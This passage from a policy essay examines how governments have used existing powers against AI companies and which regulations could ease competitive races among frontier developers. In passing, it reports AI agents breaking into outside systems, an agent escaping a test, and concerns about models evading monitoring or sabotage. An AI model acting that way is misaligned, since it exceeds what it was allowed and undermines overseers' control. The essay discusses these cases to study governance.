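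- Companies could measure how much their own AI speeds up their research. If the leader's gain is much larger than its rivals', a lag that looks stable on the calendar is growing in substance.
- If the leaders withhold their best models for a long period, the followers' progress will show how much they depended on copying.

Companies could supply most of these figures without revealing how their models work, and evaluators could publish them after a delay. A duty to report on internal models would give officials no power to block anything, so Patel could accept it more easily than a license. The reports would also give warning if a single company began to dominate, an outcome he considers unacceptable.

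## Whether governments have used their powers over AI companies to control them

Patel argues against a regulator by predicting what officials will do once they have power over an AI company. In 2026 American officials already had several such powers under laws that Congress had passed for other purposes, and they used them. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic left the fullest record because it went to court. Patel and Dean Ball joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

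### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later offered them a special version, Claude Gov, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could neither see what the Department of War did with Claude nor stop it from breaking the terms.

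For two years the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in all the department's AI contracts.

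Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible. The department also had a serious argument. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A military would understandably refuse to depend on a supplier's permission in this way.

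On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government can't do without it.

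Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party". On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

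### What Congress had passed the laws for

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the military could get steel and other goods ahead of civilian customers. The president can use it to make companies accept defense orders and fill them first. It is less clear that he can use it to make a company sell a product on terms it has never offered. No court had to decide, because the administration had apparently dropped the threat by February 27, as Lawfare noted. President Biden had also stretched the act, using it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest AI training runs.

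The designation rested on two procurement laws. Congress passed the older one, Section 3252, because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Just Security calls the process a power tailored to protecting the country's most sensitive military systems. Congress passed the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, amid alarm about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The two laws are similar, but the differences in their wording mattered to Anthropic.

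| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Advance notice to the company | The statute doesn't require it | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
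| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | Anthropic lost 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and gone beyond what the statute allows.

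By then, the government's technical case had largely failed. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could use a backdoor to disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new model before use. The government stopped defending the backdoor claim and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

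The D.C. Circuit saw the risk differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear concerns future models more than installed ones, so it doesn't depend on the failed backdoor claim. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

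The courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from almost the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and the department had awarded it contracts during that time. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term, so the majority concluded that the refusal, not the campaigning, had caused the exclusion. Lin reached the opposite conclusion, noting that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, while the private talks were still cordial. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen.

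Katsas better explains why the department waited until February. But his explanation still gives reason to worry about state power. Even if Hegseth cared only about the contract, he used a law against sabotage to pressure a supplier that would not accept his terms. He could have bought from another supplier, as he told Amodei.

His order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic went further. The government conceded that no statute authorized it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld only Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Yet the order stood for 27 days, until Lin's injunction. During that time, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

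The injunction did not restore Anthropic's position at the Pentagon either. The Pentagon's CTO said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). The other court was considering the designation under the 2018 law, and on April 8 it refused to suspend it. The judges weighed the department's wartime needs against what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic could therefore keep its contracts with other agencies but could not enter new defense contracts, as Axios reported in May in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

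On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel used a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own discussions pointed to a different kind of threat.

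The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless it also reverses the ruling in this case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere.

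### The export letter

The Commerce Department issued the directive that took Fable and Mythos off the market in June 2026. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on June 12, and Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies. It is an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular product. The department can send one without issuing a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the license requirement for foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for everyone.

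American export law has long covered software and technical data as well as physical goods. But someone abroad who uses Claude receives only its answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether this counts as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the letter an unprecedented use of export law.

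Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), adds that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter seems to have described a general danger without giving evidence about these two models.

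There are grounds to suspect another motive. The government was fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time, and the letter applied only to Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

But the danger was real, given Mythos's hacking ability and the reported way around Fable's safeguards. Officials also met Anthropic's technical staff within three days and withdrew the controls after 18 days, which suggests they did not want to ruin the company. A real security fear probably prompted the letter. Still, a hostile official could have sent the same letter, and Anthropic would have had little chance of proving the motive.

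Courts offer companies less protection against export controls than in procurement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional claims if it had sued, but it negotiated instead. Representative Sam Liccardo of California wrote to the department on June 18 with questions about what his office called a "significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), but he could not compel an answer on his own.

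### Approval without a licensing law

Anthropic had to offer the government something to get the restrictions on its models eased. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed a list of named organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department withdrew the remaining controls after a joint security review.

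For a few days, the Commerce Department decided which customers could have a private company's best model. President Trump had issued an executive order on frontier models ten days before Lutnick sent his first letter. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but Lutnick still required a license under another law.

The Economist's account of unpredictable government decisions covers OpenAI's Sol as well as Fable, so Anthropic may not have been the only company to need informal permission. Such a system is hard to judge from outside, because a company that waits for informal approval has no written refusal to show a court and good reason not to complain. The pressure on Fable and Mythos concerned foreign access and security, not the models' political opinions, but nothing in the arrangement would stop officials from privately raising other subjects later.

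### Consumer protection and political slant

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also used a much older power, its authority to enforce consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

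The FTC is relying on its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress gave it in 1938. Its stated reason is plausible, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems that summer, and a company that advertises its products as safe may deceive customers if it hides such failures. The inquiry also covers companies besides the administration's best-known opponent. The main concern is that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, can investigate a company while his colleagues on the Super Intelligence Force negotiate its voluntary safety pledges.

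Patel expected officials to use the same word, "deceptive," against a chatbot that criticized the president, and a state official had already done almost that. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might violate the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records. Bailey said he was defending accuracy, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and he objected to one that put his own party's president at the bottom. This is the clearest case of the abuse Patel predicts, and Bailey had no AI statute to rely on.

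President Trump used the government's buying power for a related purpose that month. His executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The stated reason is reliability, and the order cites a real fault, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the only ideology it names as an example of bias is diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the developer may have to pay for the model's removal.

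A government may choose what it buys, and the order says Washington should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A developer can comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model and its test results. The risk is that a developer seeking federal contracts will also change the model the public uses, because companies usually build one main model for everybody and that is cheaper than maintaining two.

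### China's combined system

In China, the same authority reviews generative AI for safety and political content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, issued interim rules with six other agencies in July 2023. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal research. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to subvert the state. The same article of the rules bans content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, which many democracies also restrict.

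A company whose service could influence public opinion must register it with the Cyberspace Administration. It submits its own security assessment along with its blocked keywords and test questions. In February 2024 a national standards committee set out what these must contain, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 built on its work. The 2024 requirements include the following:

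- **Training data:** reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand and must find at least 96 percent acceptable.
- **Keywords:** the blocklist must have at least 10,000 entries.
- **Answers:** the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the company prepares at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. It also prepares 500 that the model should answer, some of them about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse at most 5 percent of those sampled.

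The list of 31 risks includes subversion and threats to national unity, as well as discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable medical information. The committee also urged companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. But it set no pass mark for these dangers, and the tests for them are much less developed than the political tests.

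Officials also test models themselves. *China deploys censors to create 'socialist' AI*, a Financial Times article from July 2024, reported that they were putting batches of questions to models, many about political topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers for advice, guessed what to change and passed after several months. Despite the published refusal rate of 95 percent, the company could not tell what officials wanted, because the rate does not specify which answers are acceptable.

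China's system shows how easily one process can serve both safety regulation and censorship. It does not show that the first turns into the second, because the government wanted political control from the beginning and had censored the internet for decades. A test of whether a model refuses to help with bioweapons needs a question bank and a required refusal rate, as China's censorship test does, and an official could turn it into a test of political loyalty by changing the questions. American courts would probably strike down an open demand for such loyalty, but they would have more trouble stopping one hidden in a secret set of questions.

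### Would a new law make this worse?

Patel expects that officials who stretch old laws would abuse one written for AI even more. Supporters of regulation can answer that a precise statute would be harder to stretch.

The Pentagon case gives some support to both. Section 3252 was fairly precise, but that did not stop Hegseth from ignoring it. The section requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but he sent congressional committees six identical notices that did not discuss this. He also announced the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic without any statutory basis.

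The wording of the laws did matter afterward in court, and Anthropic did best where Congress had defined the government's power most narrowly. The government lost under the law that requires an "adversary" and won under the 2018 law, which mentions "any person". No court ruled under export law, which gives companies the least access to judges. Wording cannot explain the whole difference, though. The judges also disagreed about the facts, and Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought even the 2018 law did not authorize the designation.

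The courts protected Anthropic only in part, and some of their rulings took months. Lin's injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal case. Her final ruling took 171 days, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 to rule against the company. Anthropic had enough money to wait, but a startup that depended on defense contracts might have closed or given in before the first injunction. Companies that give in quietly don't sue, so the public record probably understates how well such threats work.

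A precise AI statute would not have prevented these abuses unless it also limited the older powers. Hegseth could still have used procurement law, and Lutnick could still have sent his letter. But the lack of an AI regulator did not protect Anthropic either. A regulator would give a despot one more tool, and how much it added would depend on what new powers it gave officials.

Several kinds of evidence could show which view is closer to the truth:

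- **Equal treatment:** researchers could compare how officials respond when companies they like and companies they dislike release equally capable models. If only the critics' models face restrictions, the officials' motives are the problem, and better wording will help less.
- **Choice of law:** California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and imposes fairly specific duties. If state officials who want to punish a chatbot's opinions use broad consumer protection law and leave SB 53 alone, that would suggest that precise duties are harder to abuse.
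- **Compliance after defeat:** an administration that loses in court may stop, or it may obtain the same result under another statute. The Pentagon's ban survived the March injunction because officials had used two laws.
- **The D.C. Circuit's next decision:** if the full court holds the secretary to a narrow reading of the 2018 act, careful drafting can restrain officials even when they invoke national security. If it lets the panel's ruling stand, a new AI law with a broad national security clause would offer developers little protection.

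## Which rules solve which coordination problem

Courts restrained officials best where Congress had defined their powers narrowly, but some safety rules are hard to write narrowly. An official needs little discretion to enforce a deadline for incident reports but a great deal to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for it to continue. Lawmakers who share Patel's fear should therefore accept wide discretion only for problems that a narrower rule can't solve.

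| Rule | What it changes among competitors | Official discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Each learns what the others are doing | Low |
| Audits against a common standard | Each can believe the others' claims | Low for security procedures, higher for judgments of risk |
| Liability and insurance | Each pays for the risks it creates | Low; courts decide after the harm |
| Tests with a power to block release | Nobody gets to market sooner by skipping tests | High |
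| Rules on internal use | Nobody gains by building on an unchecked model | Depends on the definition |
| Capability limits | Nobody gets ahead by passing the ceiling | Low for measuring, high for raising the ceiling |

### Disclosure and incident reports

In a stag hunt, a company will be careful if it has good reason to think its rivals are careful too. Reporting laws provide some evidence of whether they are. If a developer must report within 72 hours that an agent escaped a test, its competitors learn about the danger and can later see whether the developer fixed it.

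Companies will report more incidents if reporting doesn't automatically bring punishment. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Congress could treat minor AI incidents the same way and still let a regulator pursue serious ones.

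Regularly published figures would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The last figure may be the best early warning, because a company preparing to race has to move chips into training before it has a new model to show.

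Disclosure won't restrain a company that gains by racing no matter what its rivals do. Developers also can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed, such as the OpenAI agents' visits to US government websites. Attackers can learn from a detailed report how to repeat the incident, so the public version may have to leave out technical details or appear later.

Officials have little discretion if the statute describes the event, such as an AI agent entering an outside computer without permission, and more if it uses only the term "serious incident".

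### Audits against a common standard

An auditor can make a company's claims believable to competitors who wouldn't otherwise believe them, but the companies' auditors have to check the same things. If one auditor tests whether staff can halt a training run and another only reads the written procedure, their clean reports mean very different things.

Secrecy limits what rivals can learn from an audit. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. A competitor deciding whether to slow down must therefore trust METR's judgment without seeing most of that evidence. The decision would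 be easier if the same auditor examined every developer and published whether each had met the same standard.

The standard itself can go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Security is easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether a training system has internet access and who can shut it down. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new regulation but considers such requirements the least controversial of the current proposals.

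In a prisoner's dilemma, an audit works only if cheaters also face a large enough penalty. An audit rule that lists specific procedures leaves officials little discretion, but it gives whoever writes the list a lot of influence. If the rule instead sets a standard such as "adequate safety", the person applying it decides what that requires.

### Liability and insurance

A safeguard that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent prevents $200 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying. A developer that would pay for none of the damage still saves $100 million by leaving the safeguard out. If it were liable for all the damage, it would come out $100 million ahead by including the safeguard, and it wouldn't need to know what its rivals were doing. Liability can therefore reduce risk even where developers don't trust one another. But it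 won't stop the race if winning is worth far more than the expected damages, or if the damage could exceed what the company is worth.

Courts would also have trouble assigning blame. Lorica asks how they would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the business that deployed it. Insurers would have to price risks that are hard to measure and have little history.

American nuclear operators have a financial stake in their competitors' safety. The law requires each operator to buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers, all the operators contribute. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects plants and whose ratings influence insurance premiums. AI developers in a similar pool would have a financial reason to complain about a reckless member. But the law also caps the nuclear industry's total liability,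 so the nuclear pool would not cover the worst catastrophe.

Liability leaves most decisions to courts, which look at harm that has already happened. But if insurance is compulsory, a developer that no insurer will cover can't operate, so insurers effectively become a licensing authority.

### Tests with a power to block

If the law forbids releasing any model that hasn't passed certain tests, a company can't reach the market three months early by skipping them. This solves the prisoner's dilemma at the point of release more directly than an audit does, because a company that cheats loses the sale and also pays a fine.

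Safety tests sometimes give wrong results. If 20 of every 1,000 models were dangerous, and a test caught 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also failed 5 percent of the safe ones, it would correctly block 18 models, miss 2 and wrongly block 49. Almost three-quarters of the blocked models would be safe. The regulator would need a second, more careful examination, and someone would have to decide which result to believe. An official who wanted to hurt a company could do so by choosing the unfavorable result or by delaying the decision.

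Congress could reduce this discretion by writing the test and the pass mark into the statute. Developers would then know exactly what to train for, and the test might miss the next dangerous ability. Letting an agency update the test solves that problem but gives the agency more power. I see no way to avoid this trade-off completely, though the statute could limit updates to a few named dangers.

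A power to control releases also does nothing about a foreign model whose weights are already online, or about a company that never releases its best model.

### Models that build their successors

The companies' most important competition may happen before release, when they use their newest models to build better ones. On November 30, 2026, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

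If a company replaces its research model every three months, a two-week wait is a modest delay, about 15 percent of the cycle. If automated research shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would take up nearly half of it. The rule would therefore slow development most when development was fastest, which is probably what its supporters want. But the temptation to break it would grow at the same rate. Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause under competitive pressure, so a law would have to impose the wait on everyone.

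Other proposals would require a safety evaluation or three to nine months of public use before a developer uses a model for research. Lorica finds the evaluation more practical, though someone would still have to set the criteria. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to the developer's training systems. Requiring public use also conflicts with keeping a dangerous model off the market, because the developer would have to release the model to learn whether it was safe to use internally.

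Lawmakers would have to define recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, before they could ban it. Lorica asks whether the definition would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Companies already use AI for much of this work, so a broad ban would stop ordinary software development. A ban narrow enough to avoid that might have no effect.

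If the law banned self-improvement "without human oversight", a regulator would have to decide how much understanding counts as oversight, because a company could have an employee approve thousands of changes a day without understanding them.

The law could instead take effect once AI had doubled the speed of a company's research. To apply that test, an auditor would have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. Even with extensive access to Anthropic, METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

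Computing power is easier to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit how much of it a company spends on making AI more capable. They would rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than let real capabilities work through, because companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research. Their definition ignores activities that need little computing power. The simplest rule would restrict everything an AI company does. That would leave almost nothing to argue about, but it would also restrict safety research. Each exemption makes the rule more sensible but gives officials another category to interpret.

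### Capability limits

A capability limit restricts what companies can build, whether or not they release it. If every company stops at the same limit, none falls behind its competitors by stopping. The limit can then rise as safety improves, much as companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep AI from getting ahead of safety research.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a limit in *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, 2026. They argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards,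 but the limits would be real if an outsider judged them and sometimes refused to let a developer proceed.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure for the ceiling. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict text by the end of pretraining, the first stage of training.

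A model processes a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values are better for both.

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The four values of −ln *p* are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.92. Their average, the loss, is 0.83, so the perplexity is about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 would have a loss of 0.61 and a perplexity of about 1.85.

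overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses OpenAI disclosed. The other columns follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
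| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

The differences in loss look tiny next to the change in what the models can do. Nobody could have predicted from the loss alone that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at 0.76 rather than 0.80. A regulator choosing a ceiling would be equally uncertain about which dangers lay just below the current loss.

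**Kaplan's objections.** Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most important is that loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how such an index can put models that took different tests on one scale. The Chinese writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

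| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practice for rewards, and evidence that faulty environments contributed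 to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

**How much a ceiling would slow progress.** OpenAI's record supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A ceiling just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a ceiling would restrict more now than in 2024.

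Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still gained capability 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, a year of normal progress would take about 23 months under a ceiling. His margin of error runs from 35 to 75 percent, which corresponds to about 34 and 16 months. He isn't sure the result applies to closed models. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would move their researchers to the later stages.

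*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) identifies further problems. A company could train a model to give the letter Z a probability of zero. Any Z in the test would then make the model's perplexity infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Researchers could also keep discovering better training methods while the ceiling held, then apply a year of discoveries at once when it rose or somebody broke the agreement.

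The three still support the ceiling as part of a larger agreement, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to work on safety, and developers could improve the standard later. I think they are right, but only if the agreement also covers what finished models can do, because a ceiling on perplexity alone would push companies toward the kind of training that worries Kaplan most.

Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their published losses aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. If the test used a secret text and a fixed procedure, an official would have very little discretion in measuring the loss.

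Pachocki would keep each ceiling in place until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", but he doesn't say who would decide when that has happened. An official with that job could hold back the whole industry, or time the increase to suit a favored company. A published milestone would help. For example, developers might have to show that their monitors catch 99 percent of the sabotage attempts an outside team plants. Someone would still have to judge whether the planted attempts were realistic.

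### Which companies and models a rule covers

Most of these rules need a threshold, and legislators have mainly used training computation. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and California sets its line for frontier models at 10^26. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company knows this figure before training starts, and an auditor can check it.

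But computation becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability every year. If better methods cut the necessary computation by two-thirds, the next equally capable model would need only 4 × 10^24 operations and would fall below the threshold for the European presumption. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than computation alone, partly because it would reflect such gains.

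Thresholds based on a company's characteristics, such as its research spending, avoid this problem. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan favor them because the risks come from everything a large developer does, including experiments and internal models that a threshold on a single training run would miss. Accountants already know how to check spending, and a university that trains one large model would not be regulated as an AI company.

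Company thresholds miss small developers with dangerous models. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was far below the threshold in Anthropic's framework, yet its GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks. Lawmakers could use a company threshold to decide who must report and submit to audits, and a test of dangerous abilities to decide which models need further checks. They could also let officials designate a developer that the threshold missed, as the EU does with models, but this would add the discretion that fixed thresholds avoid.

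### What an agreement with China would need

A ceiling that binds only American companies would let Chinese developers catch up with them and then exceed the ceiling. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would need a limit that each could verify, and a way to detect cheating before the cheater gained much from it.

The time inspectors have to catch a secret training run depends on how many chips a cheater can hide. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A secret site with 20,000 chips would need 145 days, and one with 100,000 would need 29. Inspectors who visited every six months could miss either run. The chips alone for the smaller site would cost about $800 million, a small sum for a government.

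Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Some of the tools for doing this between rival states are much further developed than others.

| Method | What it can show | State of development | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centers are | In use, but can't show what the chips are doing | Low |
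| Counts at chip factories and data centers | How many chips exist and who has them | Ordinary accounting, but existing stocks are uncertain | Moderate |
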